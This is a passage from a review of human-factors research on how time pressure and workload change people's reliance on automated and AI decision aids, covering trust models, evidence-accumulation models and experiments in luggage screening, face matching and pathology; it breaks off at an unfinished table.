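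Workload has no variable of its own in the equations, but it could act through b₁ or σ. A busy operator who rarely looks at a good display learns about as little from it as an idle operator learns from a poor one, so workload could raise b₁. Workload could also make attention more erratic, which would raise σ and also the threshold θ, because θ is proportional to σ_P. Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise θ from 0.27 to 0.54 and delay the switch in the example from step 2 to step 4. Either change would make the operator slower to abandon a failing system. A tight time limit has the opposite effect, and most busy operators also face one.

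### What the pasteurisation data tested

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials. Participants tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning or recycling it. Each trial started under automatic control, but participants could switch to manual control at any time and set the pumps and heater themselves. In some series of ten trials, the automation developed a fault that grew from trial to trial, and in others the fault was in manual control. Half of the conditions had a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant, and the other half had meaningless noise.

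The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how operators divided their time between automatic and manual control. It also reproduced their tendency to stay in a single mode for a whole trial. Across conditions, the correlation between simulated and reported values ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 for trust and from 0.47 to 0.86 for self-confidence. Gao and Lee attribute the 0.47 correlation largely to one participant whose self-confidence collapsed when the fault began.

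These fits don't test the effect of time pressure, because the experiment did not vary the time limit for decisions. Gao and Lee therefore replaced f(L) with a constant, 1.9, which gave θ = 0.27. This θ implies a σ of 0.1, although the paper gives 0.1 as the variance. Gao and Lee also fitted several parameters to the same data, so the percentages do not show how well the model would predict the behavior of new operators.

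Their trials of other values show which parameters mattered most. The figures are for the condition in which there was sound and the manual fault came first.

| Parameter values | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Chosen values | 79% |
| Perfect display (b₁ = 1) | 80% |
| Nearly useless display (b₁ = 100) | 35% |
| No inertia (s = 1) | 77% |
| No response to changes in capability (s = 0) | 38% |
| No initial bias (z = 0) | 77% |
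| No threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
| High threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |

Removing inertia or the initial bias hardly changes the fit, so the reliance data provide little evidence for either. The threshold, θ, matters far more, and it is the only part of the model that depends on time. An experiment that repeated the task with several time limits would therefore be a strong test of the model. If the time limit did not shift θ in the predicted direction, the fit would quickly get worse.

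Later work has kept the model's structure without adding time. *A Predictive Autonomous Decision Aid for Calibrating Human-Autonomy Reliance* (Heintzman and Williams, 2021) uses a version of the model for an aid that helps assign search-and-rescue tasks. Its simulation draws each operator's threshold at random, unaffected by any time limit. The paper adds the idea that an operator's belief in the aid rises when the aid agrees with the operator's own first choice and falls when it disagrees. If busy operators stop making a first choice, they lose that source of information about the aid.

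### Advice as an influence on evidence

Operators of a pasteurisation plant choose whether to control it themselves or leave it to automation, whereas people using a decision aid make a separate choice in each case, often within seconds. Models of these case-by-case decisions can use response times as well as answers. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues built such a model for air traffic control.

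In their experiment, 24 people each judged 2,400 pairs of aircraft, deciding whether the two would pass within 5 nautical miles of each other. They had 8 seconds per pair. In half the trials, an aid that was right 90% of the time displayed its recommendation beside each aircraft.

| | Accuracy with advice | Accuracy without advice | Time for a correct answer with advice | Time without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
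| Advice right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Advice wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

The figures without advice come from matched trials. People using the aid were about 92% accurate overall, slightly better than either the people or the aid alone. People who gained more from right advice also lost more from wrong advice, with a correlation of 0.79.

The model has a separate running total for each answer, "conflict" and "no conflict". Each total starts at a random level and grows at a steady rate, and the first to reach its threshold determines the response. Advice can raise the rate for the recommended answer from v to v + E (excitation) and lower the rate for the other answer from v to v − I (inhibition).

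Strickland and colleagues found that advice worked mainly by inhibition. Excitation was much weaker, and the thresholds barely differed between trials with and without the aid. Unlike excitation, inhibition cannot produce an answer by itself. Suppose the threshold is 2, the total starts at 0.5 and the operator takes in nothing about the aircraft. Excitation of 0.3 per second would produce the recommended answer after 5 seconds. With inhibition alone, the operator would have no answer until they took in some evidence about the aircraft.

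The experiment encouraged this caution. Accepting wrong advice cost participants nine times as much of their bonus as rejecting correct advice, and the instructions warned them that it would cost substantially more. *Automated decision aids* (2023) compares aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time in a similar task. Participants treated the less reliable aid mainly as an advisor but accumulated evidence directly from the advice of the more reliable one. Those who accumulated more evidence this way also tended to trust the aid more, so trust may affect decisions through this process, called excitation.

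### How a lower threshold changes aided decisions

Researchers usually model a demand for speed as a lower threshold, meaning that a person responds after accumulating less evidence. An invented example shows the effect of a lower threshold when advice changes the rates of accumulation. The total for the correct answer grows by 1 per second and the total for the wrong answer by 0.5. Both totals start at a random level between 0 and 1. Advice raises or lowers a rate by 0.3. The rates are otherwise the same in every trial, although in the full model they also vary.

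| | Threshold 2 | Threshold 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers without an aid | 0% | 16% |
| Wrong advice accepted, inhibition | 13% | 30% |
| Right advice rejected, inhibition | 0% | 0.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, excitation | 23% | 36% |
| Right advice rejected, excitation | 0% | 9% |

With a lower threshold, the random starting level has more effect on which total reaches it first. The hurried operator accepts more wrong advice but also rejects more right advice, so part of what looks like overreliance is noise. Excitation adds another risk, because advice alone can then produce an answer sooner. From a starting level of 0.5, this takes 2.3 seconds instead of 5.

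Inhibition is also a disadvantage when time is short. Wrong advice slows the correct answer from a rate of 1 to 0.7, which delays it from 1.5 to 2.1 seconds at the higher threshold, while right advice leaves its speed unchanged. Strickland and colleagues conclude from this pattern that an imperfect aid may be undesirable under high time pressure. They expect an aid that directs the eyes to the right place to save time. These conclusions are predictions, because their task required no visual search and its time limit was the same throughout and seldom mattered, with people failing to respond in only 0.17% of trials.

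Treating time pressure as only a lower threshold is a simplification. *The time-course of distractor-based activation modulates effects of speed-accuracy tradeoffs* cites studies of other tasks in which pressure for speed also changed the rate at which evidence accumulated or the time taken to make the response movement. If pressure lowers the quality of the evidence, fitting a model that allows only the threshold to change will make that loss look like reduced caution.

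Advice could also shift the operator's starting point toward the recommended answer, as in the earlier calculation, where an operator who needed only 90% certainty accepted everything a 90% accurate aid recommended. A lower threshold then makes the operator follow both right and wrong advice, with almost no increase in how often they reject right advice. Strickland and colleagues tested a version of their model that allowed this shift, but their data did not support it.

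In *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis by Van Rossum (2025), 74 people judged patterns resembling QR codes, with advice from an AI or a human that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Advice mainly moved the starting point of evidence accumulation towards agreement, and this effect was stronger under time pressure. Given enough time, people leaned against the less accurate AI advice. Time pressure reduced this aversion and increased agreement with the more accurate human advice, but it did not increase reliance on the more accurate AI advice. The study used a different task and a different accumulation model from Strickland and colleagues, which may explain why the results differ on where advice acts.

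Beliefs about the advisor can also change the threshold. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, showed people X-ray images with advice, supposedly from an algorithm or from other people, about whether a bone was broken. In the first experiment, the 46 participants took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the algorithm's advice than to advice from people, but agreed with both about equally often. In the fitted model, the delay came from a higher threshold, while evidence accumulated at similar rates for both advisors. A deadline would interfere more with the decisions of people who require more evidence before responding to an algorithm, but the study did not vary time pressure.

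### A second task in the same model

Evidence accumulation models can represent workload separately from a deadline. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) describes two measures of the capacity a person gives to a task. Quality is the rate at which evidence accumulates for the correct answer minus the rate for the wrong one, and urgency is the sum of the two rates. In the paper's invented example, quality is 0.5 and urgency is 1.5.

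A second task can reduce either measure by taking attention away. In *Quantifying the effects of prospective memory and ongoing task difficulty*, people judging pairs of aircraft must also remember to respond whenever the two speeds differ by 70 knots. According to the 2026 guide, such a memory task takes capacity from the main task mostly when the main decisions are demanding, as in simulated air traffic control. People may also raise their thresholds for the main decision, which gives them more time to notice the event they must remember to respond to. So a second task may make people more cautious while leaving them with poorer evidence.

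Suppose a second task cuts the correct answer's rate from 1 to 0.8, with inhibition still at 0.3 and everything else unchanged. When the advice is wrong, the correct answer's rate drops to 0.5, the same as the wrong answer's. The operator then accepts wrong advice half of the time instead of 13%. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because waiting longer gives neither answer an advantage. The operator still accepts right advice every time, since the wrong answer's rate is then only 0.2. In this example, lost attention increases overreliance but not underreliance.

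The guide also describes a model by Boag and colleagues that combines advice and a memory task. When a remembered event occurs, it slows the totals for the ordinary answers by a fixed amount, in addition to any effect of the advice. For an answer that contradicts the aid, the rate becomes

$$v - I_{\text{advice}} - I_{\text{memory}}$$

The formula assumes that the two effects are additive. An operator under heavy load might instead stop processing one of the inputs, and the advice would then have a different effect when a remembered event appeared. Boag and colleagues crossed the presence of the aid with the memory task in an experiment, so the two accounts can be compared.

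### Responsibility as influence on the outcome

A model of a single decision doesn't show how much the operator contributes over many cases. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure this with information theory. Let Z be the final decision and Y everything that the automation has measured and recommended. The operator's causal responsibility is

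$$R = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the final decision, measured in bits, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. R is 0 if the automation's output completely determines the final decision, and 1 if the output provides no information about it.

Suppose half of the bags at a checkpoint contain a threat, and the aid and the operator are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The operator checks some bags at random, judges those from their own evidence, and accepts the aid's advice on the rest. The operator will disagree with the aid on 18% of the bags they check.

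| Share of bags checked | Share of all advice rejected | R |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 9% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.13 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |

When the operator stops gathering information independently, R falls to zero, even if they still press the button for every bag. Douer and Meyer distinguish this causal responsibility from role responsibility, the duty an organisation assigns. A queue can deprive the operator of the time needed to carry out that duty without changing the duty itself. Douer and Meyer apply the model to autonomous weapons and argue that policies of keeping a human "in the loop" are misleading, because people often contribute little even when they keep major functions.

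R measures the operator's influence, not skill. An operator who rejects 18% of recommendations at random, without looking at any bag, also has an R of 0.68, but is right only 76% of the time. Douer and Meyer state that their model ignores time and assumes that the system's behaviour stays constant. To represent a busy period, an analyst therefore has to estimate separately how many cases the operator still checks.

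### Different predictions for the same deadline

| Model | Where workload or time enters | Prediction for a busy operator | What has been tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley | Workload is one influence on reliance | More reliance, unless using the automation takes too much effort | Some links separately |
| Lee and See | Between trust and action | Trust predicts reliance less well | Sequence from belief to action, in part through Gao and Lee |
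| Parasuraman and Manzey | Other tasks compete for attention | More missed automation errors | Their evidence includes experiments with several tasks |
| Extended decision field theory | A time limit lowers θ | Faster, noisier switching in both directions | Fitted to 24 people with the time limit held constant |
| Advice changes accumulation rates | A deadline lowers the threshold, and a second task lowers quality | More errors in both directions, or more wrong advice accepted | Strickland and colleagues tested the effect of advice, with a fixed time limit |
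| Advice gives a head start | A deadline lowers the threshold | More agreement with right and wrong advice | Van Rossum varied time pressure and found the effect for some advice |
| Responsibility quantification | No variable for time | Less influence if the operator checks less | Douer and Meyer analysed it mathematically |

Researchers can distinguish between the accumulation accounts by recording response times and reporting results separately for right and wrong advice. A head start should increase agreement with both kinds of advice. Faster answers with more errors on both kinds would point to a lower threshold, while slower answers and more acceptance of wrong advice would point to lost attention. Overall agreement is a poor guide because it can rise only slightly, or even fall, when people accept more wrong advice. In the example with inhibition and a 90% reliable aid, lowering the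 threshold raises overall agreement only from 91% to 93%, although the operator accepts more than twice as much wrong advice. With excitation, overall agreement falls from 92% to 86% while acceptance of wrong advice rises.

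## Experiments on time pressure and reliance

According to the accumulation models, a deadline may either make people follow advice more or make them err more, both when they follow it and when they reject it. Experimenters have tested this by giving people an aid and varying how long they have to decide. The results conflict, and some are hard to interpret because people in a hurry can change more answers without being more willing to follow the aid.

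### Finding targets with a drone

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone task with the help of a diagnostic aid. They varied the aid's reliability and the time people had to evaluate its recommendations. People under time pressure depended on the aid more. Their overall performance improved when the aid was highly reliable and got worse when it was unreliable.

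Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describe the same pattern in an experiment by Rice and Keller (2009). People with enough time tended to ignore the recommendations of a highly reliable aid, and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure they tended to follow them, and did as well as the aid or better. The extra time apparently gave people more opportunity to overrule an aid that was more accurate than they were.

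Stress is another possible reason. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) explains that stress can move people from deliberate to intuitive decisions about whether to rely on automation. If stress were the whole explanation, people should stop complying once they have more time. In an experiment reported in *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students looked for targets in two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Each student worked under time pressure in both sessions, in neither, only in the first or only in the second.

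Students who started under time pressure did equally well in the second session whether or not the pressure continued. They had found that complying with the aid improved their results, and they kept complying when they had more time to overrule it. This looks more like a learned habit than an effect of stress. The habit was useful with an aid that was 95% reliable, but it could hurt performance if the same people later worked with a less reliable one.

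Tunstall and Rice also varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure was less beneficial when the targets were easy.

### More disagreements, more changed answers

People who are less accurate alone will disagree with a good aid more often, so they have more answers to change. Suppose a person chooses between two answers, sees the aid's recommendation, and switches to it in a share k of the cases where they disagree. Here k measures the person's readiness to follow the aid. If p is the person's accuracy alone, r is the aid's reliability and their errors are independent, the share of cases in which they disagree is

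$$d = p(1-r) + (1-p)r$$

The person then changes a fraction kd of all their answers. The table shows an invented example in which k stays at 0.5 and the aid is right 95% of the time.

| | Enough time | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, p | 90% | 70% |
| Disagreements with the aid, d | 14% | 32% |
| Answers changed | 7% | 16% |
| Aided accuracy | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Gain from the aid | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |

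The hurried person changes more than twice as many answers and gains five times as much from the aid, but is no readier to follow it. The aided accuracy A in the table comes from

$$A = p + k(r-p)$$

This formula holds even if the errors aren't independent, as long as k is the same for right and wrong advice. It also applies to a person who accepts the advice unchecked in a random share k of cases and judges the rest alone.

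Experimenters can avoid this problem by measuring how much evidence people examine, how often they switch when they disagree with the aid, or what fraction of the distance between their initial answer and the aid's advice they move. Aided accuracy can also show a change in k. When the aid is better than the person and k is constant, aided accuracy must fall whenever p falls. If it rises under time pressure and people have not become more accurate on their own, k must have increased. The hurried person in the table would need a k above 0.9 to do better than the unhurried one.

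The drone experiments meet this test, because time pressure improved performance with a highly reliable aid. The habit also persisted once the students had more time, which is further evidence because they then had no reason to be less accurate alone. The formula may also explain why the benefit was smaller with easy targets. If people already get 93% of them right, accepting every recommendation from an aid that is 95% accurate adds only 2 percentage points.

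### How much of an image people search

Rieger and Manzey (2020) ran two luggage-screening experiments in which people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. Participants worked without an aid, with a highly reliable one or with a less reliable one. The aid gave its advice before the inspection in Experiment 1 and after it in Experiment 2.

When the advice came before the inspection, time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid, but when the advice came afterward, it harmed only the people without an aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

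The result of Experiment 2 could occur without greater reliance on the aid. Even if k stays constant, an aid reduces the harm from time pressure to 1 − k times what it would be without one. If k is 0.8, a loss of 10 points shrinks to 2, which an experiment could easily miss. In Experiment 1 the aid didn't reduce the loss, so people may have trusted what they saw in the image even when they had little time to look at it.

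These accuracy results don't show how much of the image people checked, so Rieger and Manzey used the mouse-window method in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support in a Visual Search Task*. Participants looked for target letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure varied from trial to trial in one experiment and from block to block in the other. Time pressure reduced sensitivity only when people worked alone. Both time pressure and the aid led participants to uncover less of the image. With the aid, their sensitivity was always lower than the aid's own.

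The area a person uncovers doesn't depend on how often they disagree with the aid, so the objection doesn't apply to this measure. But people without an aid also search less when they are in a hurry. An experiment can therefore show that time pressure increases reliance only if a deadline reduces search more with an aid than without one.

The luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues allows this comparison because its 45 participants worked both with and without the 85% reliable aid. Participants with 5 seconds per bag uncovered 14.7% of the image per second, compared with 11.3% for those with 10 seconds. They searched about as much of the bags that contained a weapon, but stopped searching harmless bags earlier. The aid also made people stop searching harmless bags earlier. However, the shorter deadline did not reduce the search significantly more with the aid than without it, and its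 effects on accuracy and response time did not differ significantly with the aid either.

The aid could hardly have reduced the harm from time pressure on accuracy, because participants with 5 seconds were right 83.7% of the time and would have gained only about 1 percentage point by accepting all of its advice. Following the aid would have helped more on sensitivity, where these participants scored 1.96, well below the aid, but the aid did not significantly reduce the harm from time pressure there either.

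The aid tended to signal a threat, so hurried participants who relied on it more should have become more inclined to signal one too. Instead, they became less inclined to do so, with their average criterion rising from −0.24 to −0.05. Counting missing answers as "no threat" may explain part of this shift.

Hurried participants did rely more on another shortcut, which was to expect the weapon in its usual place. The weapon was in the same quarter of the image in 70% of the bags that contained one. People with 5 seconds were 4.8 points more accurate when it was there than when it was elsewhere, while people with 10 seconds were equally accurate wherever it was.

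Rieger and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found greater reliance because they used much stronger time pressure. They also note that their participants had little reason to depend on the aid, since they were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it. In the drone experiments that found a benefit, the aid was highly reliable, and people who overruled it usually did worse as a result.

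### Matching faces after the pictures have gone

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. They could take as long as they liked to respond.

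Each participant judged 26 pairs at each viewing time. The aid was wrong about two of the 26, and Hua and colleagues told participants it was 92.3% reliable. The pictures were gone by the time participants saw the advice, so they could not look again to verify it. The experiment therefore tests how people combine advice with evidence they already have, but it does not test whether they would have looked again given the chance.

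The table's first column of results is calculated from the averages Hua and colleagues report. The last column is an estimate of k, the gain from advice divided by the gap between the person's own accuracy and the aid's.

| Viewing time | Accuracy before advice | Aided accuracy | Answers changed | Readiness to follow, k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 0.50 |
| 5 s | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 0.51 |
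| 10 s | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 0.49 |

People gained significantly more from advice with 2 seconds than with 10, and they changed significantly more answers. Hua and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance, but acknowledge that less accurate first answers gave people more opportunity to change them. The estimates of k suggest that this opportunity explains the whole difference in gain, because people closed about half of the gap between themselves and the aid at every viewing time.

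Estimates of how often people switched when they disagreed with the aid show a similar pattern. If people's errors were independent of the aid's, participants switched in 45% of disagreements when they had 2 seconds, 46% with 5 and 42% with 10. Switching may have increased slightly when the time was cut from 10 seconds to 5, but it did not increase from 5 to 2. The true figures could be a few percentage points higher, because participants probably did worse than average on the pairs that the aid got wrong.

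Confidence mattered far more than viewing time. The next table again assumes independent errors.

| Confidence in the first answer | First answers correct | Switches per disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Guess" | 57% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 63% | 41% |
| "Definitely" | 74% | 22% |

Even when participants were "definitely" sure of an answer, they were right much less often than the aid. When such an answer conflicted with the aid's, the aid was right about four times in five. Participants would have been most accurate, at 92.3%, if they had accepted every recommendation. Time pressure could have helped them by making them doubt their own answers more, but their confidence was fairly similar at all three viewing times.

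Hua and colleagues expected hurried participants to accept more of the aid's errors. When the aid was wrong, its advice reduced participants' accuracy by 44% of the initial value with 2 seconds of viewing time, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10. The difference was not significant, but each person saw only two errors per viewing time, so the experiment can't rule out that time pressure makes people accept more errors.

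In an earlier experiment with an easier face-matching test, the results were in the expected direction but not statistically significant, despite a large sample. Hua and colleagues think people's first answers were already too accurate for a clear effect to show. This fits the formula, in which time pressure and advice can change aided accuracy only a little if p stays close to r.

### How much weight pathologists give to advice

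When people give a number instead of choosing between two answers, researchers can measure how far they move towards the advice. If a pathologist first estimates 20%, an AI system's estimate is 40%, and the pathologist then revises to 30%, the advice has a weight of 0.5. A larger disagreement doesn't by itself increase this weight.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a measure of this kind with 28 people who worked in pathology, most of them for more than 15 years. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with estimates from an AI system. In each round, they judged half of the images against a 10-second countdown.

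| | No countdown | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Mean error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |

The increase in weight was statistically significant. Rosbach and colleagues see it as a sign that people anchor more strongly on AI advice under time pressure, meaning they don't move far enough from it. They cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues on predicting students' performance, in which a time limit also made it harder for people to move away from the AI's prediction.

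However, a pathologist whose own estimates get worse should give more weight to the AI. If two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight for the AI's estimate is

$$w = \frac{e_P^2}{e_P^2 + e_{AI}^2}$$

where e_P and e_AI are the typical errors of the pathologist and the AI. Suppose 0.48 is the best weight when there is no countdown. If the pathologist's mean error rises from 13.6 to 15.3 points and the AI's stays the same, the best weight rises to 0.54. The close match with the observed weight is partly luck, but it shows that an increase of this size need not be a bias.

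The measure can also rise when people ignore the advice, because it counts how far the final estimate moved from one made two weeks earlier, regardless of direction. Suppose a pathologist's first estimate is 30% and the AI's estimate is 60%. If the pathologist's second estimate differs from the first by 8 points in either direction by chance, the measure gives an average weight of 0.22. If time pressure doubles this random difference to 16 points, the average weight rises to 0.40, although the AI has had no influence.

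Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression, which takes direction into account. The weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the pathologist's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This supports the main result, but noise could still contribute to the change in weights. If the countdown makes the earlier estimates less precise, a regression gives them less weight and can shift some of that weight to the AI's estimates, because they also carry information about the true percentage.

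The study counted a judgment as correct if it was on the right side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold for one type of genetic test. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment equally often with and without the countdown, but there were so few cases that the data are compatible with a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction. The mean error in these cases was larger under time pressure (27.8 points versus 19.4), and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the bias became more severe. However, each mean comes from 19 estimates that varied widely, so chance could easily have produced the difference.

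Rosbach and colleagues also note that pathologists usually feel time pressure because they have many cases, not because of a countdown. Like screeners with a quota, they can spend less time on some cases and more on others.

### Advice before or after a first answer

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, studied a task in which checking advice takes much longer than a glance. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Its average score was 0.70, counting one point for the best medicine and half a point for an inferior one.

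Some participants saw the recommendation and a short explanation together with the puzzle. Others answered alone first, then saw this help and could revise their answer. A third group was randomly given one of these forms of help or none on each puzzle. A fourth group never got help. To create time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues displayed one timer for the whole session and another that counted down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Participants could exceed the 60 seconds, but then had less time for other puzzles.

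In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without the timers. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that participants gave as their own answers.

| When advice came | Time per puzzle, without → with timers | Accuracy, without → with timers | Overreliance, without → with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 86 → 44 s | 0.66 → 0.51 | |
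| With the puzzle | 76 → 41 s | 0.77 → 0.74 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| After a first answer | 79 → 55 s | 0.79 → 0.76 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Random mixture | 76 → 54 s | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.44 |

Time pressure significantly increased overreliance among people who saw the advice with the puzzle. The increase was much larger than among people who saw the advice later, which suggests that the first group used it to avoid working through the rules. They saved a lot of time this way and lost little accuracy on average. Even when the AI was wrong or suboptimal, a hurried person might have chosen the same inferior medicine without any advice, but that should have raised overreliance in both groups.

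The smaller experiment, with 159 people, found no significant increase in overreliance. For advice shown with the puzzle, overreliance was 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them. Each participant alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers, and those who had worked with timers kept up a similar pace after the timers disappeared. As in the drone task, the effect of time pressure continued after the pressure ended. Experiments that test the same people with and without time pressure, including those on faces and tissue images, may therefore underestimate its effect.

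Swaroop and colleagues found that people differed widely in how much they overrelied, and those who overrelied in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis of the group with mixed assistance, the half who overrelied more scored 55% on hard puzzles under time pressure when the advice came first, and 70% when it came after their own answer. The other half did about equally well in either order, and were faster on hard puzzles when the advice came first.

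*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time people had to study a case before their first answer from the time they had to make a final decision. People were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of having less time to study the case depended on the task. Participants tended to keep their first answer, so a short deadline after the advice may have left them too little time to reconsider that answer.

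These experiments suggest that time pressure can increase or decrease reliance on advice, depending on when it occurs. People who have had no time to form an opinion may have little to go on except the advice, while those who have already answered can save time by ignoring it. The luggage results don't fit this pattern neatly, because the aid protected people from time pressure only when its advice came after the inspection. Hurried screeners might have kept looking because accepting the advice could save only a few seconds per bag, compared with most of a minute per puzzle.

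### Asking the automation for a plan

In all of these studies the advice appeared automatically. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, tested automation that people had to activate themselves. They analysed data from 16 people, mostly students, who could match missiles to missions by hand or use an automatic planner. The planner's solutions met all strict requirements but were usually not the best possible.

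Participants had five minutes in each of two scenarios. In the scenario with high time pressure, new orders reversed the priorities of the missions after three and a half minutes, which left 90 seconds to revise the plan. The odds of making more calls to the automation were twice as high in this scenario, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 3.42. Neither overall performance nor the sequences of actions participants used to solve the problem differed significantly between the scenarios.

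The new orders made people plan twice, so having more chances to call the automation could explain this result too. If a participant calls it in half of all planning rounds, regardless of the time available, the odds of at least one call are 1 to 1 after one round and 3 to 1 after two, a bigger increase than the one observed. A fairer test would have people make the same number of plans in both scenarios and change only the time.

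Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the automation when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others had refused to use it because they didn't know the algorithm or thought they could do better by hand. Boussemart and colleagues had the impression that the change of orders hurt people trying to find the best possible plan the most. The participant with the best score under high time pressure considered the automation good enough. He ran it after the new orders arrived, accepted almost all of its plan and reassigned two missiles.

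## Evidence on workload and reliance

Even when no countdown limits the time for each case, operators with several tasks must take time from the others to check the automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this with 40 people in a simple flight simulation. In four 30-minute sessions, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and managed the fuel in several tanks. A computer monitored the aircraft's gauges for faults, and participants had to catch any it missed.

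*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with 24 adults. Sixteen times in every 10 minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges moved off centre, signalling a fault. If the computer detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within 4 seconds. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault disappeared.

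In one group the computer's reliability stayed constant, with the computer catching 14 of the 16 faults for half of the participants and 9 for the others. In the second group it alternated between 14 and 9 every 10 minutes. Both groups therefore had to catch an average of 4.5 faults per 10 minutes. After 40 minutes, people with alternating reliability were catching more than 80% of the faults the computer missed, while detection stayed low in the group with constant reliability. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

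Participants in the 1993 study detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the automation was. Constant reliability therefore harmed detection only when people also had manual work, as the attention model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* would predict.

The constant group missed more faults than the alternating group and did not do significantly better on the tracking and fuel tasks. Participants had been told to focus on those two tasks, so looking away from the gauges could have been a sensible choice if it had improved their performance on them.

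A separate experiment in the 1992 report varied the competing work directly. Participants watched the gauges themselves, and for 10 minutes at a time the computer took over either the tracking or the fuel task. They then responded to gauge faults faster, and their accuracy improved, though the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. The benefit shrank with practice, so competition between tasks may be strongest for people who are new to the work.

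An operator's failure to notice faults matters less when the automation misses few of them. Suppose one operator notices 80% of the faults missed by a computer that catches 9 of 16, while another notices only 30% of those missed by a computer that catches 14 of 16. In both cases, an average of 1.4 faults out of 16 get past both the computer and the operator. But the second operator is in more danger if the automation stops working altogether.

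### Alarms and silence

Operators can depend on automated alarms in two ways. Compliance is acting on an alarm. Reliance, in the narrow sense, is taking silence to mean that all is well and attending to other work. Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens used simulated drone control to build a model of automation use based on this distinction. In the model, false alarms reduce compliance, while misses reduce narrow reliance because silence no longer means that nothing is wrong.

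*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) cites a 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues that fits the second prediction. When the automation missed many targets, people looked at the automated task more often while it was silent. The distinction matters most under high workload, because trusting the automation when it is silent helps people with their other tasks, and an operator who has no other tasks gains little by looking away.

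In the original model, compliance and narrow reliance were independent, which is a reasonable approximation of what a well-informed operator would do. The first row of the table describes an aid that gives 30 alarms in 100 cases. The other rows show the effect of removing six of its false alarms or six of its misses.

| Aid | Alarms that are right | Silences that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 21 hits, 11 misses, 9 false alarms | 70% | 84% |
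| Six fewer false alarms | 88% | 86% |
| Six fewer misses | 75% | 92% |

Removing false alarms makes alarms much more credible but barely changes what silence means. But in the 2007 experiment, Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley found that false alarms reduced both compliance and narrow reliance. People may have lost trust in the whole aid, even though its silences were still informative.

The aid in the first row comes from Schuler and Yang's experiment in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*. Forty-one students each did 100 trials of 10 seconds. They steered a drifting circle back to the centre of one display and looked for people in four photographs on another. They could see only one display at a time, and switching took half a second. Schuler and Yang counted a response as blind if the participant followed the aid without opening the photographs.

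| | First 25 trials | Last 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
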